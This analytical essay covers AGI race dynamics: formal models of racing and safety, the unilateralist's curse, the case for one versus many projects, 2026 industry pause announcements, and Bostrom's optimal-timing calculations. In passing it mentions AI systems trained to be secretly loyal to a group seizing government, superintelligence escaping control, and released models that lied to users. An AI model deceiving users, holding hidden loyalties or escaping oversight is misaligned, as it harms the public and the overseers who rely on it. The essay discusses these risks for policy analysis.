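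The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a foreign government may be unable to tell a training run for superintelligence from one for a better chatbot. If an intelligence explosion takes eight weeks, the government has only that long to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. It might fail to act in time, or it might strike much earlier on a mistaken suspicion. If the project has several data centres, damaging one may only delay it.

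In 2025 Wang left Scale AI to lead superintelligence research at Meta. This doesn't contradict his argument, which concerns countries seeking military dominance, but a Chinese official might reasonably wonder how to tell an American company's superintelligence research from an American bid for military dominance.

The argument still applies in 2026. Forethought warns that countries outside the first AGI project might steal its model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it physically. Ord thinks that racing to superintelligence to dominate or disarm the other side isn't strategically viable. These threats also make it hard to hold a decisive lead without conflict. There is little point in racing for a small lead unless it can become decisive, but that possibility gives rivals their strongest reason to attack before it does. The project would then have to survive their attacks as well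 as stay ahead of their research.

Forethought therefore wants excluded countries to receive large benefits from AGI and believable assurances that nobody will use it to violate their sovereignty. Adversaries have given each other believable assurances before. Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy bombers by sawing them in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side could see them from the air. A project's promise not to use its superintelligence against anyone is a weaker assurance, because the project would still have the superintelligence.

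## How the number of rival projects changes the risk

Competition can make an AGI project dangerous. A team that expects to lose may skip safety work to catch up, and the leading team may then skip some too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this risk, which other researchers have since built on.

### A race in which safety costs speed

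In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster for everyone.

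A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team has to go just below *s* − *D* to win. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to it, because that is the chance that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore holds back as long as

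*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. So the leader can afford a safety level of *D*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the lead. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best and second-best teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1). If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the average safety level is 1/(*n* + 1) and the risk of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

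A larger *µ* means that capability matters more, compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, leads are twice as long on average, though a leader that is already completely safe has no use for a longer one. The general formula, for *µ* of at least *e*, allows for this in its last term:

risk = 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*)

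The risk falls to about 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five. Halving enmity would have the same effect as doubling *µ*, because the risk here depends only on their ratio.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk of disaster when teams know less about each other. The table gives their results for an enmity of 1.

| Capabilities range from | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
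|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance makes the teams safer because a team that can't tell whether a rival is close behind gains only a small extra chance of winning by cutting its precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can even reduce the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and all five are very unlikely to be weak.

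In most conditions, though, risk in the model is lower with fewer teams, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But the model assumes that every team knows how to be completely safe and skimps only in order to win, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and face no risk. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a single project could still cause a disaster by mistake. The model leaves out that risk and measures only the danger that comes from hurrying.

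### Sharing the prize and watching each other

Armstrong and colleagues also thought that reducing enmity would help. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied one way to do this, in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make from AI. The losers then mind losing less, because some of the winner's money goes to causes they care about.

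Suppose companies with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to causes they like moderately well, and regard money going to those causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues' formula then gives an effective enmity of 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.625. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the pledge lowers the risk from 67 to 49 percent with two companies and from 83 to 73 percent with five. In this example, the risk with five companies that share the prize is still higher than with two that don't.

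The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed it, so nobody would lose by signing first. Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain from joining, especially when the race was most dangerous. But a company that had just built the most powerful technology in history might be able to ignore a court order to pay.

In the original model, each team makes one choice and can't respond to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves, with the leader eventually stopping to wait for either safety or its rival to catch up.

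In a model of two rival firms, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, so the firms could end up racing just because each expects the other to.

The firms tolerate a lot of risk before they prefer to slow down, because they count only their own lost profits. Suppose their profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race and by 10 percent if they keep pace with safety. They do better by slowing down together only if racing brings a risk of disaster of more than 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would be more willing to slow down if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

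In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to hold back if each can hide its progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, seeing a rival's progress can instead make teams less careful. Each team chooses only once, so a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, and nobody can punish it for doing so. AI companies can watch and respond to each other over many years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them is about to finish.

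Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from the first to the second, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may use for capabilities research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the chance only to about 54 percent.

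The slower path looks so much safer because Gan assumes that each year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, going slowly could increase the danger by exposing people to dangerous systems for longer.

In Gan's model, companies hurry because speeding up improves their odds of winning the prize, and because each counts only its own share of the danger it adds for everyone. With more companies, each one races harder. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also can't show how strongly the prize attracts real companies, because Gan set that strength to produce the racing speed he had assumed at the start.

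### The most optimistic company decides

Companies could also cause a disaster without racing, by disagreeing about whether a system is safe. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, some scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

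If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Suppose launching a certain AGI would be a mistake, and each company that could launch it, though careful and well-meaning, has an independent 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one launches it is 16 percent with one company, 29 percent with two and 58 percent with five.

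Real companies read the same research and run similar tests, so their mistakes would be less independent than this, and the curse would be weaker. Giving every company a veto creates the opposite danger, because the most pessimistic one then decides. If each company had an 84 percent chance of recognising a good launch, requiring all five to agree would block a good launch 58 percent of the time.

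A majority vote does much better than either. With the same five companies, it would approve the mistaken launch about 3 percent of the time and the good one about 97 percent of the time. Five independent judgements are very useful if the companies combine them into one decision, but dangerous if each company acts on its own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg likewise advised people in this position to give weight to the rest of the group's views before acting alone. A company that believes it is in a race will find this advice hard to follow.

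### The case against a single project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded that the overall effect of centralising Western AGI development is very unclear but probably bad, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Their paper for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they presented as a rough research note, defines centralising as either merging all the Western projects, which in practice are American, or shutting down all but the leading one. Centralising would have an advantage if fewer projects meant less racing and fewer mistaken launches.

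A single project would have more resources than any of today's companies and no domestic competitor to check it. Competition gives companies a reason to sell their best systems widely and cheaply, whereas a single project could keep its best systems for itself or charge whatever it liked for them. It would also probably work more closely with the government, so power would be less divided between them.

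The project would also escape much of the scrutiny that rivals now give each other. Davidson and Hadshar worry that a small group could train an AI to be secretly loyal to them. In the worst case, the group could use the AI to seize the government and set up a permanent dictatorship. Competitors are among the few outsiders with both the great technical skill needed to notice a secret loyalty and a reason to look for one. A law could impose checks on the project, but the people running it could abandon those checks more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

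Merging the American projects could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. A longer lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous point. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The merged American project might also become slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it hard to justify a pause once it was ahead.

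Security is similarly uncertain. A government could probably protect one project better than five, but spies would also try harder to get into it, and sooner. A very large project could be harder to protect than several small ones. In a reply to a reader, Hadshar gives the example of a government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000. There would be fewer computer systems to defend but many more people who could leak.

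Davidson and Hadshar think regulators could control the worst effects of racing between American companies, and they put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent. They are less sure that anyone could control a single project with so much power, and they had seen no convincing plan to stop it from ignoring its own checks and balances. But they think getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than choosing between one project and several.

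### What their readers replied

One commenter compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn that contains some aligned systems and some misaligned ones. Each additional project adds a draw, and the commenter thought one bad draw could be enough to cause a catastrophe, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. If each project has a 5 percent chance of producing a catastrophic system, five independent projects have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this risk doesn't require the projects to disagree, since projects that make the same judgement can still have different luck.

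Davidson answered that one good project might save everyone. A careful company could find a reliable alignment method and share it, publish strong evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power, or show rivals that developing AGI safely is commercially possible. The commenter thought a shared alignment method would very likely help but doubted that companies would give competitors something so valuable.

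Suppose each of five projects independently has a 40 percent chance of building an aligned AGI. If one aligned system is enough to protect people from the rest, the chance of a good outcome is 92 percent. If one misaligned system is enough to prevent a good outcome, the chance is 1 percent. With a single project, it is 40 percent in either case. So whether more projects raise or lower the risk depends almost entirely on whether defenders or attackers have the advantage. Davidson thought a good project's influence would outweigh a bad one's by a large margin for the next few years, but accepted that this could easily reverse once AI systems can design weapons capable of ending the world.

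The commenter later became more pessimistic about companies competing to be safe. Several had released models that plainly lied to their users, and many people, including the commenter, kept using them because they were so capable. One of the note's two writers agreed and had also become more worried about racing. That writer still thought two projects were probably better than one, but now thought two were probably better than six.

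Other readers objected to the note's security argument. If a spy has a 50 percent chance of stealing a model from a single project, splitting the spy's attention across three projects might lower the chance to 33 percent for each. But the chance of at least one theft would rise to 70 percent. Hadshar replied that the government might be able to protect between two and five projects well enough, even if it could protect one better. That is a fair answer only if there are few projects, because every company with a dangerous model would need the same protection.

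Another reader pointed out that the case against centralising depends on AI takeover being unlikely. If the first superintelligence will escape human control, it hardly matters how its owners would have shared power. Hadshar answered that even people who expect a takeover could reasonably oppose centralising, because it might make the race with China worse. This is true, but people who expect a takeover have less reason to fear a human dictatorship and more reason to want only one carefully watched builder.

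One commenter thought centralisation would greatly slow progress, and cited nuclear fusion. By this account, many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding with a plan to build one very large machine, and progress nearly stopped. Another reader replied that fusion had probably needed better magnets and materials anyway. If the first commenter is right, a single project would be a poor choice for a donor who wants AGI soon, but might suit one who wants more time for alignment. Davidson and Hadshar were not keen to gain time this way, because they thought bureaucracy would also make safety work slower and less competent.

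### Designs between one project and many

Some proposals would limit dangerous launches without giving one organisation control of everything. In one, a single project would do only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models for particular uses and sell access to them. This would prevent a race to train larger models. The central project couldn't lobby politicians or sell anything, so it couldn't charge monopoly prices. But it would have the most powerful models before anyone else, so outsiders would have to watch it closely.

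Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need permission from a central body before training a much more capable model. This comes close to the shared decision that works well against the unilateralist's curse. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, the government could also make the leader sell its competitors a model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

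An international project would also share control among governments. Forethought's preferred coalition of democracies resembles Intelsat, which Hadshar and her colleague William MacAskill have suggested as a model. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with a majority of the votes and gave it up within ten years as more countries joined. But a satellite network doesn't let its largest member overpower the others, and a country would find it much harder to give up control of a superintelligence.

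A coalition without China would also leave out the most important rival. Several readers of Davidson and Hadshar's post asked why the whole world shouldn't share one project. One reply was that merging the American and Chinese projects probably did make more sense than merging only the American ones, because the US government can regulate its own companies but nobody can regulate both countries. But Hadshar thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree. A reader added that each would probably keep a secret project and use spies to bring home the shared project's discoveries.

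Ben Goertzel now argues for spreading AGI as widely as possible. In 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, a network on which developers can offer AI services to each other without a central owner. He wants AGI to develop on networks like this, much as the internet and Linux did, so that no company or government can control it. This is a big change from his earlier hope that one well-meaning group would build AGI first and use it to stop others from building malevolent ones, a power that the founders of an open network don't get from it.

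Gan's model partly supports him. In the model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each would also face all the danger its research added. The companies would therefore slow down to the same pace as under a common rule. Real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and Gan notes that rivals abroad can read whatever they do publish.

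But openness also lets more people launch an AGI. Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show *Doom Debates* and wants to halt the development of superintelligence, expects that nobody could control a superintelligence with the wrong goals. If he is right, keeping the network free of owners does little to reduce the danger, because nobody could order it to stop. Goertzel's plan makes the most sense for people who fear the owners of AGI more than AGI itself, and who think many good systems could contain a bad one.

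### Slowing down together in 2026

In autumn 2026 the leading AI companies began to say openly that they wanted to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slowing AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

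Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI had already been working on safety with its two main competitors for several weeks. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, promising safety controls and audits but accepting no limit on speed. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties, and expects it not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

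OpenAI's September pause in training went further. The company says the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI is uncertain about its rivals' standards, and this kind of uncertainty makes pacing difficult in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced in a second essay that it had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

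UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, as part of the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security wasn't good enough by January. But he acknowledged that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time.

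Six weeks is a significant sacrifice in an industry where the best model typically holds first place for about seven. Still, neither company waited for the other. OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic in November, and both released new flagship models in November. In Gan's model, when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the world gets only part of the benefit that a common rule would bring. The two pauses do show that a leading company can stop some of its most important work for weeks without collapsing.

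Amodei wants the law to require much more. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, lists compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could also block training or releases, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, adds that a regulator could make the wait much longer and that some safety work would be exempt.

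OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on superintelligence a few hours later. Companies would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It has promised to publish its own results, which would help rivals see how far it had got. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI also hasn't said what the government should do to a company that breaks the rules.

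The other big companies were divided. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said the industry doesn't need to slow down. Nvidia sells chips for AI, so it would get fewer orders if companies built fewer new models.

The companies asking for limits have interests too. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because only large companies can afford to comply. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas AI companies are arguing in public before voters who mostly distrust them. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but leaves regulators to set the threshold. If they set it low, Sacks's objection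 becomes much stronger.

A slower race could also save the companies money, since each new generation of models costs much more to train. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and its share price rose 16 percent on the day he published it. Investors evidently didn't expect a six-week delay to ruin the company. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a pause of a year or more, during which a rival might overtake it permanently.

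Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release the companies' most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Competitors and regulators mostly can't see those models, so they have to judge how dangerous the race has become from older systems and what the companies choose to reveal.

Even companies that trust each other may not be legally able to agree on a slower pace, because the agreement could count as a cartel under American competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law that set the same limits for every company would solve this problem, but Congress hadn't passed one eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

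## How much delay is worth buying

A delay gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer. But in the meantime, people die of diseases it might have cured, and a nuclear war or an engineered plague could strike before it can help. If Anthropic's six-week postponement delays superintelligence by six weeks, about 7 million people will die in that time. Whether the delay is worth it depends partly on how much it reduces the danger and partly on whose lives count.

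Nick Bostrom has examined how much delay is worthwhile under two moral views. On the impersonal view, which counts all the value an outcome contains, including the lives of future people, he found that an enormous delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction even slightly less likely. On the person-affecting view, which counts only the effects on people who exist now, he found that the best delay is usually a few years, and sometimes none.

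### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with what looks like an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second it delayed settling the supercluster.

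He nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 percent of that time, which is also the average loss from an extra 1 percent chance of extinction. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, or longer if the stars last longer.

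Even on this view, delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the total risk. A pause that cut the risk from AI by 5 percentage points but raised the risk from other causes by 10 points would be bad for future people too.

Some people reject the whole approach. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the idea that risks to humanity's existence carry an extraordinary moral weight that ordinary risks don't. It says the belief that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy, medicine or war comes from Bostrom's paper.

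Bostrom had already noticed in 2003 that his conclusion changes if only existing people matter. They can't benefit from advanced technology unless it arrives before they die, so they would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He did not try to calculate the balance.

### What the 97 percent figure means

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long it is worth delaying superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will die soon without it. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

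His simplest model allows only two choices: launch superintelligence now, or never. Without it, he takes the average person to have 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy when

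(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97 percent.

At exactly 97 percent, each person would have a 97 percent chance of dying today and a 3 percent chance of living about 1,400 more years. The average is 42 years, slightly more than 40. The 97 percent figure is a break-even point for the average number of years and does not measure how dangerous superintelligence is.

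Even if launching at a 96 percent risk is better than never launching, waiting may be better still. A patient who would choose a very dangerous operation over none at all should still wait a year if a much better surgeon will be available by then. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists these thresholds in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk", but Bostrom told a reader in the comments that it could be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable", because the simple model ignores how the extra years are distributed among people and whether people value later years as much as earlier ones.

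The threshold also depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. It also falls if people care less about years in the distant future. At the 3 percent annual discount rate that Bostrom uses in later models, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the threshold to about 44 percent, less than half the original figure.

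### Choosing a launch date

In Bostrom's next model, people can launch whenever they like, and safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it to 18 percent, so the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. But about 2.5 percent of people die during that year, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel, and there is little reason to wait.

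If the risk is 50 percent, a year's work raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent. That is a relative gain of 10 percent against the same 2.5 percent loss, so waiting is clearly better. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
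| 10 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years corrects an apparent slip in Bostrom's table, which a commenter found by running the model again.

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it hardly improves, people die during the delay for little reduction in risk.

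Bostrom then changes his assumptions about how people value the years they might gain. He adds a discount rate of 3 percent, then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and finally that each extra year matters less to someone who already has many, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and in every row the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

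| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3 percent discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These changes are fairly small, considering how different the assumptions are. The pace of safety research has a much larger effect on the remaining risk. Under the last row's assumptions and with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when launching still has a 21 percent chance of killing everyone. If safety work halved the risk every year instead, the best time would be after 3.6 years, when the risk would be only 4 percent.

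People of different ages have conflicting interests in when to launch, which the averages don't show. In the version where all years count equally, suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Someone with ten years left would do best with a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose from a gamble, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should generally launch sooner. It might wait longer if it thought people who reach 70 have already had a full life, but Bostrom rejects that idea for a world in which medicine could restore the old to youthful health.

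### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* divides the wait into the time before AGI is technically possible and any deliberate pause between then and full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers will then be able to study the real system and use its help.

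In one of his examples, AGI is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI is possible, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, and then at 25 percent a year for one year. After that it falls by 5 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year from then on. The best pause is about nine months if today's risk is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent.

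A pause of 1.3 years lasts exactly as long as the two fast periods together, during which the risk roughly halves. Many of the best pauses in his other examples also end just when he assumes progress slows. The case for a short pause therefore depends largely on his guess about when the easy gains in safety research will end. His guess is reasonable, but nobody has ever studied an AGI, so there is no evidence for 1.3 years over five.

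Bostrom also models the option of reaching AGI sooner. If AGI is ten years away, today's risk is 50 percent, and safety improves by 5 percent a year in the meantime, the best plan in the model is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully.

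This is probably the best argument for funding a fast project that also takes the danger seriously, but it requires that the project be able to pause when it reaches AGI. Bostrom accepts that a front-runner's pause ends when a competitor catches up, and that the current lead is only a few months. If hurrying to AGI leaves rivals close behind, the project may have lost the chance to pause, which was the reason to hurry.

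In another version, when people first build the system, they know only that its risk is somewhere from 1 to 99 percent. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and they launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. With AGI five years away and safety improving by 10 percent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another example, good test results let people launch two years earlier on average, at a slightly higher risk.

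Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A launch date fixed years in advance would waste that information, whether the date was early or late.

### How a pause can make things worse

In his models, people can simply choose the launch date. In practice somebody has to arrange the delay, and he lists more than a dozen ways this could backfire. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. If a pause exempts national security, AI work may move from companies to the armed forces, where fewer outsiders can see it. If only some countries obey a ban, the others will be the ones developing AI.

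Computer hardware could also keep improving during a pause, so when the pause ended, developers could train far more powerful systems all at once, without having learned from the intermediate ones. And a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become oppressive or keep the ban forever.

The danger of a pause depends on who carries it out. A leading company that slows down by itself needs no new authority, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but officials may keep it too long or write rules that add paperwork without reducing the risk. An international agreement with inspections could prevent secret work in rival countries, but it would leave nowhere for AI development to continue if the ban became permanent. Bostrom sees more promise in a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with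 inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

One commenter objected that several of these dangers describe pauses that fail, such as one that drives the work underground, and so don't count against a pause that works. That is true, but a funder can only pay for an attempt and can't know in advance whether it will work. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so his list is a good reason to design a pause carefully but a much weaker reason to oppose every pause. Most of the list doesn't apply to scholarships or safety research, which can reduce the risk without forcing anyone to stop.

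### Objections to counting only existing people

The paper dismayed Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that the paper leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make others care about them. He also thinks it measures how long and how pleasantly people live but ignores most of what they want. He guesses that an average person would think you were mad if you offered them a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Neither he nor Bostrom has survey evidence on this.

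Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He dreads the paper reaching policymakers, and he complains that Bostrom can disown its reckless conclusions by saying he was only exploring one moral view.

Other readers made similar complaints, and Bostrom answered some of them in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but that it might deserve some weight in a more complicated ethical position, so it was useful to work out what it implies. He also separated the consequences of a launch date from the question of who should choose it, comparing the choice to an operation that the patient still decides whether to have. One reader expected people to quote the paper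 loosely as a case for speed, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

This is a fair defence of studying one moral view at a time, but it is less convincing for a paper that calls surgery "a better analogy" without adding that the analogy is better only if future people don't count. An operation that goes wrong kills one patient, but a failed launch would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but he left it out to keep the paper short and says he may never do it.

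A commenter called habryka pressed the point about future people, arguing that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He was also confident that practically all politicians, if asked, would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, though on a strict person-affecting view it might be no loss at all.

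Bostrom replied that governments still act more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. They spend far more on today's population than on storing nuclear waste safely, and often leave their successors with large debts. Both men could be right, because governments could care about future people but care less about them than about present citizens.

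Another commenter calculated how much a little concern for future generations would lengthen the delay. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a purely selfish population should wait eight months, which gives it a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, leaving about 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years. The longer wait would lower the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent, but roughly a quarter of the people alive today would die before the launch. Someone who would accept this tradeoff can use Bostrom's model to argue for quite a long delay.

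### Longer lives without superintelligence

Haste does well in Bostrom's calculations largely because people would die of old age while waiting for AGI. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, fewer people would die during a delay. He tests an extreme case in which everyone's risk of death drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI is possible. If AGI is available immediately, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a starting risk of 50 percent, and from 6.3 to 18 years at 80 percent. With a lower discount rate, the best pause is 15 years at a starting risk of 50 percent and 34 years at 80 percent.

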